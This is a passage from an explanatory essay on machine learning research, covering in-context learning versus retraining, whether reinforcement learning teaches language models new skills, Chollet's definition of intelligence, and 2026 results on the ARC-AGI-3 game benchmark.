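Some researchers think better use of context could largely replace further training. Dou and colleagues argue that a model that could really learn from documents would become a specialist as soon as it received the right ones. Further training is expensive, and it can cause catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses old skills as it learns new ones. Adding text to the context window doesn't change the weights, and users can correct or remove the text at any time.

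Dwarkesh Patel argued the opposite in a 2025 essay. He imagined teaching the saxophone by letting a student try once, sending her away at her first mistake, and writing notes for the next student, who had never played either. However good the notes were, no student could read them and immediately play well. He thinks a model that starts every job with the same weights and some written instructions is in roughly the same position.

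His analogy fits some skills better than others. It fits the saxophone because playing depends on fine movements that nobody can fully describe. Tax rules are already in words, so a model that reliably followed written rules would not need to practise a new tax code for years. Judging by the CL-bench results, the models of 2025 were not reliable enough to do this.

Theory also suggests a limit on what context can do. In prompt tuning, a training program leaves the model's weights fixed and adjusts a few lists of numbers placed before the user's text. *Skill Neologisms* (Berthon, Astorga and van der Schaar, 2026) cites research which found that this works only if the new task is not too different from those in pre-training, because the weights must already contain the mechanisms for it. Inside the model, an ordinary word is also a list of numbers, so if no adjusted lists of a certain length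 can get the model to do a task, no text of that length can either. A longer text might still succeed, especially if the model can write out its reasoning to break an unfamiliar task into familiar steps.

Berthon and colleagues showed several open-source models three examples of a logical operation on strings of three bits, then asked for another answer. One operation, XOR, outputs 1 when two bits differ, and the other, XNOR, outputs 1 when they are the same. Adding the word "XOR" to the examples improved accuracy substantially, and by more than a written description of the operation did. For XNOR, neither the name nor a description helped. "XOR" is about 15 times as common as "XNOR" in recent text, so the models had probably learned the operation along with its name. They couldn't use the definition of XNOR to answer correctly, even with it in their context window. Larger models that reason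 step by step could presumably do both.

Some methods fall between relying on context and retraining the whole network. Berthon and colleagues add a new "word" to a model's vocabulary for each skill and train only the numbers that represent it. The original weights don't change, so the model doesn't forget its old skills. In their experiments, a model could combine words for skills it had learned separately. The method still needs a set of training examples for each skill, and it probably has the same limit as prompt tuning.

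Other researchers change some of the weights while the model is reading. Lee and colleagues compared sleep with a 2025 method that trains part of the network on the text in its context. Over the first 8,000 tokens, the 2025 method's advantage over an ordinary model stayed roughly constant, while the advantage from sleep grew. This is weak evidence against changing the weights, because Lee and colleagues read the 2025 method's results off a published chart, and its inventors designed it mainly to preserve information after the text had left the context window. In the Kalamang study, Aycock and colleagues changed the weights of a much simpler system, an ordinary translation model, by training it on the example sentences. It translated about as well as a large language model with the grammar book in its context.

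Some skills also need more experience than a context window can hold. AlphaGo Zero learned from 4.9 million games. At about 200 moves a game and one token a move, those games would fill nearly a thousand context windows of a million tokens each. Even if they all fitted in one window, a model would have to consult them at every move. AlphaGo Zero could discard its old games because training had already changed its weights to favour better moves.

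## Reinforcement learning: new skills or better use of old ones?

AlphaGo Zero could learn from its first random games because a program that plays against itself wins half the time. But a language model may fail every attempt at a hard mathematics problem, which leaves no success for training to reinforce.

In a common method called group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the model writes several answers to the same problem, and a program gives each one a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The training program then computes an "advantage" for each answer:

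$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{\sigma}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward for answer i, $\bar{r}$ is the group's average reward, and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards (plus a tiny constant to avoid dividing by zero). Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If one answer out of eight is right, its advantage is about 2.6, and each wrong answer gets about −0.4. If all eight are wrong, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing from the problem. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that this wastes exactly the problems the model cannot yet solve.

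Suppose a model solves a problem once in 100 attempts. About one in 13 groups of eight attempts will then contain a success. If it succeeds once in 100,000 attempts, only about one group in 12,500 will. A computer a thousand times faster would help here, because it would get through those groups a thousand times sooner. This is in line with Foster and colleagues' theorem that more computation can make up for poor coverage. But if the model lacks a skill that every solution requires, its success rate may be so low that no practical number of attempts is enough.

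### What a base model can do in many attempts

To find out whether RL adds anything new, researchers compare the trained model with its base model after giving both many attempts. They use pass@k, the chance that at least one of k answers is right. For a problem with a success rate of p, this is

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

If a model's success rate on a problem is 0.001 per attempt, its pass@1 is 0.1%, its pass@256 is about 23%, and its pass@1,000 is about 63%. Few users would want a model that needs a thousand attempts, but the successes show that it can produce the right answer.

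A model can improve on pass@1 and get worse on pass@k when k is large. For example, a base model might solve one of a test's two problems 20% of the time and the other 1% of the time. After RL, it might solve the first 90% of the time and the second never, because training changed weights that affect both. Its average pass@1 would rise from 10.5% to 45%, but its average pass@256 would fall from 96% to 50%.

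Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in mathematics, programming and problems with pictures. The RL-trained models did better with one attempt, but their base models overtook them when each model had tens or hundreds of attempts. On one set of mathematics problems, a base model with 32 billion weights beat its RL-trained version by about 9 percentage points with 128 attempts. In another experiment, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% during RL, while pass@256 fell. Yue and colleagues conclude that the RL methods of the time mostly made models better at finding solutions that the base model could already produce.

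Guessing alone doesn't explain the base models' right answers. It could help in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), where answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a thousand random guesses per question would find the right answer to 63% of the questions. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind right answers to some of the hardest problems. The base model had produced at least one valid solution to 24 of the 25 school word problems they checked, and to 5 of 6 AIME problems, not counting an unclear case. Guessing also can't explain the results in programming, where an answer has to pass a series of tests.

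*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) reports something similar for a smaller model. After RL, the model solved 29 school word problems that the base model got wrong when it always chose the most likely next token. When the base model sampled its answers, it solved each of the 29 at least once in 64 attempts, and on average it was right 23.5% of the time. RL had therefore mainly made the model more reliable on problems it could already solve.

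That is still a big improvement for anyone who wants a right answer the first time. Yue and colleagues suggest that RL might still add new abilities with longer training, better exploration, or tasks in which the model acts and sees the results. Distillation did add new abilities in their comparison. A model trained on a stronger model's written solutions did better than its base model, however many attempts each was given.

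### Longer training

Mingjie Liu and colleagues reported in *ProRL* (2025) that prolonged RL can take a model beyond the abilities of its base model. According to *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), this happened on tasks the base model did badly, such as two-dimensional letter puzzles. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* also found a modest gain, from 30.0% to 40.8% accuracy, when training resumed for 2,000 steps after progress seemed to have stopped. Accuracy here excludes answer formatting, which is where RL had helped most.

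*RL Grokking Recipe* argues that evidence of new abilities often comes from large, mixed collections of training problems, which makes it hard to tell what was new to the model. The researchers instead invented families of problems that call for unfamiliar strategies. A model trained with RL in stages learned to solve every problem in one family.

These results are more compatible with those of Yue and colleagues than they may seem. A base model that solves a puzzle once in a million attempts will almost certainly score zero at k = 256. If RL raises its success rate to 100%, researchers could call that either a new skill or the amplification of a very rare one. No finite number of samples can show that the base model's probability of success was zero.

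### Learning to combine skills

Another way to test whether RL teaches new skills is to control which skills a model has beforehand. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) taught models invented operations on strings of characters. A model might know how to carry out f and g separately but have no practice applying one after the other. After RL, models could carry out combinations they had not seen, including longer ones than any in the RL training. They could also combine the operations of a different task, provided they already knew each one separately. Training the models to predict the text of the same examples had none of these effects.

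Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, also found that models learned to recombine skills. The task was Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. With 2, 3, 4 and 5, for example, one can make 26 as (3 × 2) + (5 × 4). After RL, models could solve problems with more numbers than they had trained on, and problems whose solutions had a structure they had not seen in training. They learned balanced solutions, like the one above, before deeply nested ones, and they continued to struggle with expressions nested on the right, like 4 × (5 + (3 − 2)). This may be because a model that writes from left to right must start such an expression before it has worked out the part in brackets.

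Other experiments are less encouraging. In *OMEGA* (2025), models trained with RL on separate mathematical skills often solved more than 69% of the problems on each skill, but almost always failed to use two together. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) found that practice on combined tasks also improved the individual skills, but practice on individual skills might not be enough for combined tasks.

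Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026), in *Select and Improve*, looked at what RL does with the methods a model already has. Their problems used arithmetic with only 11 numbers, written in scrambled symbols so that ordinary arithmetic would be little help. In "evaluation" problems, the model had to apply a series of operations to a known number. In "inversion" problems, it saw the result and had to find the starting number. The researchers taught a model with 1.5 billion weights to work forwards, backwards, or either way at random, using problems with two to five steps. Then they applied RL on problems with six to nine steps. These are the scores on the longer problems before and after RL:

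| Methods taught | Evaluation | Inversion |
|---|---|---|
| Forwards only | 97.1% → 99.3% | 10.7% → 11.0% |
| Backwards only | 11.9% → 11.6% | 38.9% → 96.0% |
| Both | 64.3% → 97.1% | 27.1% → 94.1% |

A model that could use both methods quickly learned which one to use for each problem. RL also made the backward method much more reliable on long problems. But a model that could use only one method never discovered the other, even though the other method would have solved the problems it was failing.

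In another experiment, the model had to solve several of these problems in a row, using each answer in the next problem. It learned to solve three to five in a row if it had seen examples with two before RL, but RL brought no improvement if it had seen only single problems. Krishnamurthy and colleagues note that this is "in tension" with Yuan and colleagues' result.

### Questions about invented people

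Cheng, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite*, tested combining skills on text closer to ordinary language. They wrote biographies of invented people so that the facts could not have been in any model's pre-training data. The biographies covered 39 relations, such as spouse, boss and business partner. A model with 1.5 billion parameters memorised some of the facts in training and received others only in its context window.

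This gave the researchers two component skills: following a chain of memorised facts and following a chain of facts in the supplied text. The combined task required both. For example, a question might ask for the occupation of the business partner of a magazine's new chief editor. The supplied text would identify the editor, and the model would have to remember who her business partner was and what his occupation was.

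Cheng and colleagues tested the model on three kinds of new questions. Some used chains of relations that had appeared in training, some used familiar relations in a new sequence, and the rest included at least one relation absent from the training questions.

| Training | Familiar chains | New sequences | New relations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combined questions | 90% | 76% | 18% |
| Component skills | 35% | 28% | 24% |
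| Component skills, then RL on combined questions | 73% | 61% | 51% |
| Component skills and combined questions together, no RL | 80% | 63% | 43% |

The first model had trained on about 181,000 combined questions, but it did worse on new relations than a model that had never seen one. Another table gives its score as 8%, which would make the contrast larger. The first model seems to have memorised particular chains without learning how to follow an unfamiliar one. The third model did much better on new relations after RL on only 12,800 combined questions.

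To test whether a model needed both component skills, the researchers trained models on just one and applied the same RL. Neither generalised well. They also trained other models on small numbers of combined questions until those models scored about as well as the model with both component skills. RL then barely improved these models, but it nearly doubled the scores of the model with both component skills. Models with the same initial success rate can therefore gain very different amounts from the same experience.

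The model also had to learn the component skills well. When Cheng and colleagues stopped the preliminary training early, the model generalised poorly after RL. The results improved sharply with twice as much training and levelled off after three times as much. RL on the component skills alone helped little with the combined questions, which agrees with *OMEGA*.

RL also changed where the model went wrong. Before RL, the model with both skills usually made its first mistake early in the chain, and 86% of these mistakes involved facts in the supplied text. After RL, the first mistake came nearly three-quarters of the way through on average, and 70% of first mistakes involved memorised facts. The model had largely learned to connect the two sources, and its main remaining weakness was recalling what it had memorised.

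Cheng and colleagues argue that RL created a new skill, because the model solved more questions after RL than before, even when both versions had 512 attempts. For the models that had started with combined questions, this advantage disappeared at about 32 attempts. But the skill may not have been entirely new. Before RL, the model with both component skills already answered 24% to 35% of the combined questions in one attempt, so RL had plenty of successes to reinforce. The model then applied what it learned from those successes to questions it had probably never got right.

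The last row of the table also suggests that RL is not the only way to get this result. Ordinary training on a mixture of all three kinds of question reached 43% on new relations, not far below the 51% with RL. The evidence that component skills matter looks stronger than the evidence that RL does. Teaching component skills rather than combined questions before RL also gave better results in repeated runs and in a model from a different family.

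### Useful habits and suitable problems

Some prior concepts help with many kinds of problem. Gandhi and colleagues studied four habits in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (2025): checking one's work, going back after a mistake, setting intermediate goals, and working backwards from the desired result. Models that already showed these habits improved more under RL. A little further training on examples of the habits enabled models without them to improve substantially, so Gandhi and colleagues conclude that the habits are a cause of self-improvement.

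One likely reason is that a model that notices a bad step and retries it succeeds far more often, as in the earlier example of a 30-step proof, so the training program has more successes to reinforce. The benefit depends on how reliably the model recognises its own mistakes.

The choice of training problems also matters. Krishnamurthy and colleagues describe *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (Charlie Zhang, Graham Neubig and Xiang Yue, 2025) as finding that RL strengthens a model's reasoning and prepares it for harder problems when the training problems are slightly harder than those in pre-training. Their own experiment fits this. The model that knew both methods scored 96% on problems with six to nine steps if it had practised on problems of that length, but only 60% if it had practised on shorter ones. It already did well on many of the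 shorter ones, and a model learns as little from a group of answers that are all right as from a group that are all wrong.

A small amount of outside knowledge, such as a few dozen worked solutions from a teacher, can make many more problems learnable. Cai and colleagues sorted problems by how many attempts a model needed before its first success. In each of three rounds, a teacher wrote solutions to 20 problems, half of them very hard for the model and half just beyond what it could solve in 256 attempts. The model trained on these solutions and then practised with RL. Averaged over five models, the share of test problems solved within 256 attempts (pass@256) rose 9.8 percentage points above the base models, while ordinary RL lowered it by 0.5. Lucky guesses may have inflated some of the scores, since two of the three tests were AIME papers, where every answer is a whole number from 0 to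 999, but the base models had the same number of guesses.

A model's current success rate doesn't fully determine which problems are useful for training it. In *Beyond Solvability*, Zhou, Ling and colleagues (2026) followed 2,048 mathematics problems through 20 rounds of RL. Among problems with similar success rates at the start, the model often improved steadily on some but made no progress or got worse on others. Training on only the 41% of problems that had responded well gave the same final accuracy in 3.6 times fewer steps. Identifying those problems took a full training run, so developers can't get this speedup directly, but a much shorter trial run could predict many of them.

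### When component skills are not enough

Qu (2026) argues in *Primitives and Paths* that whether RL creates new abilities depends on how often the base model produces a complete solution within a practical number of attempts, and on whether it can carry out each component skill when told exactly what to do.

Qu calls it *amplification* when a model has the component skills and sometimes produces complete solutions. RL makes these successes more frequent, so most of the gain is in pass@1. A model that has the component skills but rarely combines them is *composition-limited*. RL may teach it the combination, but only if a complete solution turns up during training. Otherwise the model first needs worked examples, easier problems, or rewards for partial progress. A model that lacks a component skill is *acquisition-limited*, and developers usually need to teach it that skill before RL can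 help much.

Qu tested this with two operations on strings of five digits. F moves the first digit to the end, and G adds 3 to the first digit, so that 8 becomes 1. Applied to 82345, F gives 23458, and G then gives 53458. Each test problem was a sequence of two to four operations that included both F and G. Qu trained three small models in different ways and then gave them all the same RL, which rewarded an answer only if every step was right. The table shows pass@1 before and after RL, averaged over three RL runs:

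| Training before RL | Qwen3-1.7B | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| F only | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| F, then 100 combinations | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| F, then 300 combinations | 0.3% → 17% | 0.1% → 23% | 0.5% → 40% |
| F and G | 0% → 0% | 0% → 48% | 0% → 0% |
| F and G, then 100 combinations | 6% → 45% | 55% → 98% | 5% → 31% |
| F and G, then 300 combinations | 75% → 99% | 96% → 99% | 19% → 87% |

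Models that knew both F and G carried out each one almost perfectly, but before RL they never solved a test problem combining the two in 64 attempts. Two of the three models then learned nothing from RL, even though they had every component skill they needed, because there was no complete solution to reinforce.

Gemma seemed to be an exception, so Qu looked at its training records. Before RL, it had solved 6 of the 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts. At that rate, we would expect it to solve fewer than one of the 150 test problems, so its score of zero on them is not surprising. A few successes were apparently enough for RL to build on, but they were too rare to show up in a small test sample.

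The component skills still made a large difference. After 300 worked examples of the combined task, even before RL, models that had started with both F and G solved 19% to 96% of the test problems on the first attempt, while models that had started with only F solved at most 0.5%. The models that started with both skills had seen more examples in total because of their extra training on G, but they needed far fewer examples of the combined task.

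One result doesn't fit neatly into Qu's scheme. Models that had learned F and then 300 combinations used G correctly in some complete solutions but almost always failed when asked to carry out G alone. The five-year-old in Chi's study showed the reverse pattern, knowing facts about classmates but not using them to recall names. A test of a component skill can evidently miss a skill the model has.

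Qu uses the three situations to reconcile the earlier findings. Yue and colleagues' base models could already produce complete solutions, so RL mostly amplified those solutions. Yuan and colleagues' models knew f and g but not how to combine them, so RL could teach them something new. When RL fails on hard problems, the model may lack a component skill, or it may produce complete solutions too rarely. That rarity could also explain why Krishnamurthy and colleagues' model failed to learn combinations while Yuan and colleagues' models succeeded. Confirming this would require measuring how often each model produced a complete solution before RL.

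The boundaries between these situations depend on computing power. A problem that a model solves once in 100,000 attempts is out of reach for a developer who can run a thousand attempts, but not for one who can run ten million. Faster computers can therefore turn some composition-limited problems into cases of amplification. They help much less when a component skill is missing, because even a very large number of attempts may then all fail. For such cases, Qu recommends more "mid-training", a stage between pre-training and RL in which developers train a model on selected material. According to Qu, Zhang, Neubig and Yue found that moving part of a fixed computing budget into this stage can substantially improve what a model later gains from RL.

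Qu acknowledges that the experiments don't yet show that testing component skills improves predictions when we already know how often the model produces complete solutions. Cheng and colleagues' results suggest it might, since their models responded very differently to RL despite having equal success rates.

### How far these results reach

Most of these experiments used models with between 1 and 8 billion weights, and the clearest used invented tasks. Krishnamurthy and colleagues' RL runs took two to three hours on at most four graphics processors. Researchers chose this scale because it let them decide exactly which skills a model had before RL, which is nearly impossible for a large model trained on much of the internet.

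If the only reward is for a correct final answer and every answer in a group is wrong, the advantages are zero regardless of the model's size. Large models are likely to run into this less often on a given task because they start with more component skills and better habits. Developers may also reward individual steps, or let the model run its code and read the error messages, so that it can learn something from a failed attempt.

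Qu's problems contain two known operations, but it is much harder to say which component skills a real task requires. There are usually several ways to prove a theorem, for example, each requiring different skills. If a model fails, researchers may not know whether it lacks a skill or has failed to combine the ones it has.

Even the results on real mathematics may not generalise to other subjects. Yue and colleagues relied heavily on the Qwen2.5 models, and Krishnamurthy and colleagues cite research finding that these models reason well before any RL. RL would therefore have many existing solutions to amplify on school and competition problems. In a field where the base model rarely succeeds, the same RL method might do less, or it might teach the model more that is new.

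## Unfamiliar games: how quickly the newest models learn

Researchers can't list everything a large model learned before it met a task, but they can invent tasks that should be new to every learner and count how much experience each learner needs. Chollet (2019) argued for this approach in *On the Measure of Intelligence*. He objected that AI researchers mostly measured skill at particular tasks, such as chess, although a developer can produce any amount of skill with built-in knowledge or training data. A person who plays chess well must be a good learner, because nobody is born knowing how to play, but a chess program's skill may come from its programmers.

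Chollet therefore defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skills across a range of tasks, given its prior knowledge, its experience and the difficulty of generalising from that experience. His formula is

$$I = \operatorname*{Avg}_{T}\left[\omega_T\,\theta_T \sum_{C} p_C\,\frac{G}{P+E}\right]$$

T is a task, $\theta_T$ is the level of skill that counts as solving it, and $\omega_T$ is the value we place on solving it. C is a curriculum, meaning everything the learner sees, does and gets as feedback while learning the task, and $p_C$ is the probability of that curriculum. The sum includes only curricula that lead to enough skill, so a learner that usually fails gets little credit. G is generalisation difficulty, P is prior knowledge and E is experience.

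Chollet measures all three against S, the shortest program that solves the task. H(S) is the length of S in bits, and H(S | x) is the number of bits it takes to produce S when x is already available. If $L_0$ is the learner before training and B is the shortest program that does as well as possible on the training examples, then

$$P = \frac{H(S)-H(S\mid L_0)}{H(S)}, \qquad G = \frac{H(S\mid B, L_0)}{H(S)}$$

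P is the share of the solution that the learner starts with. G is the share that neither the learner at the start nor B contains. E is the sum, over every training step, of the share of the solution that a perfect learner in the same position could have picked up from that step.

Here are three invented learners and a task whose shortest solution is 1,000 bits long:

| Learner | Bits known at the start | Times it must meet each missing bit | P | E | P + E |
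|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick | 200 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1 |
| Slow | 200 | 10 | 0.2 | 8 | 8.2 |
| Well prepared | 600 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1 |

If the quick and slow learners reach the same skill and have the same G, the quick one is about eight times as intelligent on this task. The well-prepared learner has the same P + E as the quick one, because the formula counts a bit of prior knowledge the same as a bit of experience. Its head start limits its G to at most 0.4, compared with 0.8 for the other two. A system that could do the task before training would have a G of about 0, so it would score almost nothing however well it performed.

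### Objections to the definition

Many people would call a system intelligent if it could do many things well, however it acquired its skill. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter took roughly this view when they summarised some 70 definitions of intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Chollet accepts that skill is the right measure when only the task matters, and he doesn't claim that his definition is the only true one. He wanted a measure that would direct research towards machines that can handle situations their makers did not foresee.

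The formula is also impossible to apply exactly, because no general method can find the shortest program for a task. Chollet concedes that measuring all of a system's prior knowledge would be impractical, and recommends comparing only systems with similar priors, which people and language models don't have.

Chollet says that a test should control for knowledge about the world but not for priors about how to learn, because those priors are part of the intelligence we want to measure. He admits that the line between the two is partly subjective. The line is especially hard to draw in a language model, because pre-training seems to supply both and stores them in the same weights.

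The definition also leaves out computation. Chollet lists computing, time, energy and risk as other kinds of efficiency that researchers could add, but his formula counts only information. A learner that needed years to process each chess lesson would therefore score the same as one that understood the same lessons at once.

### New games without instructions

Chollet co-founded the ARC Prize Foundation, which released a set of small video games in March 2026 to test this kind of efficiency. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes how they work. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and takes one action per turn: pressing one of up to five keys, undoing the last move or clicking on a cell. Some games allow only a few of these actions. The player knows that it is playing a game and should try to win, but has to find out what the actions do and what counts as winning.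 The game changes only when the player acts, so there is no penalty for thinking slowly.

The designers tried to make the games depend only on "core knowledge", a term from developmental psychology for the expectations that people seem to be born with, such as that objects persist and move as wholes and that some objects pursue goals. The games can also use symmetry, gravity and bouncing. They contain no letters, numbers or pictures of familiar things, and green doesn't mean "go". But players can still rely on the idea of separate objects, which was among the most useful concepts in Dubey and colleagues' video game.

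Each game has several levels. The first is an easy tutorial, and later ones combine what the player has learned so far, much as a staircase function builds on its lower terms. The designers considered two games too similar if one program could solve both and was at most half as long as two separate solutions combined. They also used programs that play at random to find levels that a player could win by luck. Outside the tutorials, they allowed at most one win in 10,000 attempts.

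There are 135 games. Anyone can play the 25 public ones. ARC Prize uses 55 "semi-private" games to test commercial models and keeps the other 55 for a competition. The private games are harder, and most of their mechanics don't appear in the public ones.

The foundation says that humans can solve 100% of the games, but this doesn't mean that a typical person can. Ten people tried each game, and the designers kept it if at least two of them completed every level on their first attempt. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports 458 participants. The paper reports 486, which includes people who tried games that the designers later rejected or changed.

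### How the score works

If a model completes a level in a actions and the human baseline is h, its score for the level is

$$s = \min\left(1.15,\ \frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

The baseline is the median number of actions among the people who completed that level, so those who gave up don't affect it. If the baseline is 10 actions and the model takes 100, the ratio is 0.1 and the score is 1%. A model that takes 20 actions scores 25%.

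In practice, the official test would give nothing to the model that needed 100 actions, because ARC Prize saves money by stopping a run after five times the human baseline, which here is 50 actions. The lowest possible score for completing a level is therefore 4%. The cap of 1.15 limits the reward for beating people by a wide margin. The paper says no level can score above 115%, but its formula allows 132%. This discrepancy matters little because no game can score above 100%.

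Later levels count more. In a game with five levels, the weights rise from 1 for the first level to 5 for the fifth and add up to 15. A model that matches the human baseline on three levels and gets stuck on the fourth scores 6/15, or 40%. A model that finishes all five but takes twice as many actions as people scores 25%. The overall score is the average over all games, so a low score can mean that a model learned slowly or never worked out most of the games.

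ARC-AGI-3 counts only actions that affect the game, so a model can reason for an hour between moves without lowering its score. The score therefore measures sample efficiency within the game, not the computation or time that learning takes. The designers limited the prior knowledge that the games require, but the score doesn't account for how much a player already knew.

### From half a percent to 100%

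StochasticGoose won a preview competition in the summer of 2025 by trying many actions with few concepts. It was a small image network that used reinforcement learning to predict which actions were likely to change the screen, and it scored 12.58% on three hidden games. According to the paper, both top entries explored as much as possible so that they might win by chance.

At the full launch in March 2026, the best of four leading language models, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50% on the semi-private games. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports lower scores for two later models, 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7. Opus 4.8 then reached 1.5%, but ARC Prize had changed the instructions to encourage models to carry information from one turn to the next. ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* explains that it didn't retest the six earlier models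 because this would have cost about $40,000. Some of the small rise may come from the new instructions.

The first large jump came in July. GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 7.8%, and ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports 30.16% for Anthropic's Opus 5. ARC Prize had time to test the model only at its "high" level of reasoning, so its best possible score might have been higher.

In September, ARC Prize tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses. A harness is the software that connects a model to the game and controls what the model can see of its earlier turns. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, the Standard harness carries forward notes the model selects. The Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's reasoning from earlier turns and condenses long conversations, so the model can reuse its earlier work. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 62.7%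 with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter.

ARC Prize's *Results* lists four more scores above 97% by the middle of November, with one score for each model and no mention of the harness:

| Date (2026) | Model | Setup | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | Official harness, original instructions | 0.50% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | Official harness | 7.8% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | Official harness | 30.16% |
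| September | GPT-6 Astra | Standard harness | 62.7% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Provider Adapter harness | 99.9% |
| 13 October | Gemini 4 Argon | Not given | 97.46% |
| 9 November | Claude Fable 5.2 | Not given | 97.72% |
| 10 November | Gemini 4 Carbon | Not given | 99.09% |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 | Not given | 100.00% |

We shouldn't read the whole column as one trend, because the harness alone changed Astra's result by 37 percentage points. With the Standard harness, results still rose very quickly, from 30% in July to 63% in September.

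When ARC Prize tested Astra, the baseline for each level was still the median number of actions taken by people who completed it. With the Provider Adapter and maximum reasoning, Astra used fewer actions than this baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize found that leading models tend to play about as efficiently as people once they have worked out the rules, although it had expected AI systems to need many more actions even in games they could solve. The early scores near zero therefore probably came mostly from games the models never understood, rather than from slow but steady learning.

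Astra learned these games in fewer actions than most of the people who completed them, but at a much higher cost. The Standard run cost $26,098 for 55 games, or about $475 a game, and the Provider Adapter run that scored 99.9% cost about $340 a game. ARC Prize paid its human testers roughly $13 for each game they tried, and half of all attempts ended within 7.4 minutes. Price is only a rough guide to computation, but the gap is large enough that Astra's small number of actions probably depended on a great deal of computation.

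Some recent models still do poorly on unfamiliar games. In November, Inkling 2 Small scored 81.7% on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles but 2.55% on the ARC-AGI-3 games. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 78.1% and 5.81% in October. The puzzles come with worked examples of the rule, while in the games the player has to produce its own evidence by choosing what to try. Being able to find a rule in given examples evidently isn't enough to do well at the games, though these models may also have had less help from the harness.

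### The same model with a better memory

In July, OpenAI ran what amounts to an experiment on memory, reported in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The company was puzzled that GPT-5.6 Sol, which had finished a Pokémon game, did so badly on simple puzzles. The company found that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could still see its past moves and brief notes about them, but not the plans and conclusions behind them, so it had to work out the game again on every turn. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters, which is enough for at most about 42 screens of 4,096 cells each.

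OpenAI changed both settings without changing the model's weights. It kept the reasoning from earlier turns, and it summarised the model's history when it got too long instead of cutting off the beginning. On the public games, the score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, while the model wrote about a sixth as much.

This is the tripling in OpenAI's title. Press reports such as The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* made the effect look larger by comparing 38.3% with the 7.8% on the official leaderboard. But the 7.8% is from the semi-private games, which are harder, so the difference reflects both the better memory and the easier public games. The headline's comparison with Opus 5 has the same problem, because Opus 5's 30.16% is also from the semi-private games. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would score 48% on the public games, which would put GPT-5.6 Sol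 below the average tester even with the better memory.

The two changes were made together, so we can't tell how much each contributed. OpenAI also trains its models with their earlier reasoning available, so some of the gain may have come from restoring the conditions the model was trained in, and another company's model might gain less. ARC Prize replied that it uses the same setup for every model to keep comparisons fair. Both have a point, since ARC Prize wanted to know which model is better with minimal help, while OpenAI wanted to know what its model could do as customers use it.

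ARC Prize's own tests of Astra give better evidence, because they vary memory and reasoning separately on the semi-private games:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

With the Standard harness, raising effort from low to maximum increased the score by 45 points. With the Provider Adapter, the effort setting made almost no difference, and Astra scored higher with no extra reasoning than it did with the Standard harness at maximum effort. More reasoning on each turn seems to have made up for some of the information the model no longer had, but keeping that information worked better. In games solved with both harnesses, the Provider Adapter runs also used 49% fewer tokens.

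The score of 35.2% with no reasoning does not fit the pattern in the rest of its column, possibly because a model with no private reasoning does its working in the visible reply, which it can carry forward. Scores in the right-hand column are near 100%, which leaves little room for reasoning to help. On harder games, the effort setting might matter even with a good memory.

Memory alone can't explain Astra's success. GPT-5.6 Sol, with its reasoning preserved and its history summarised, scored 38.3% on the easier public games. Astra had the same kind of memory and scored at least 96.7% on the harder games. The difference must come mainly from the models, although the two harnesses may not have been identical.

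Astra's notes may be part of the explanation. The model invented a compact notation for each game, with entries such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1" for a planned sequence of changes to coloured mechanisms. ARC Prize found these notes more precise and denser than other models' notes. In a separate test, where Astra could also write and run programs, it began a maze game with a program for finding its way, then added one for combat and one for predicting the movements of patrols. Like the runner who coded digits as race times, Astra used concepts it already had, in this case algebra and programming, to fit more into a limited memory.

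### Help from outside the model

Before the launch, researchers at Duke University built a harness that let a model write Python programs to search and process the record of its moves. They developed it on three public games and solved all three in about as many actions as people took. ARC Prize then tested it on the full public set, which the researchers had not seen. On a variant of a game called TR87, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% without the harness and 97.1% with it. On another game, BP35, it scored 0% both with and without the harness.

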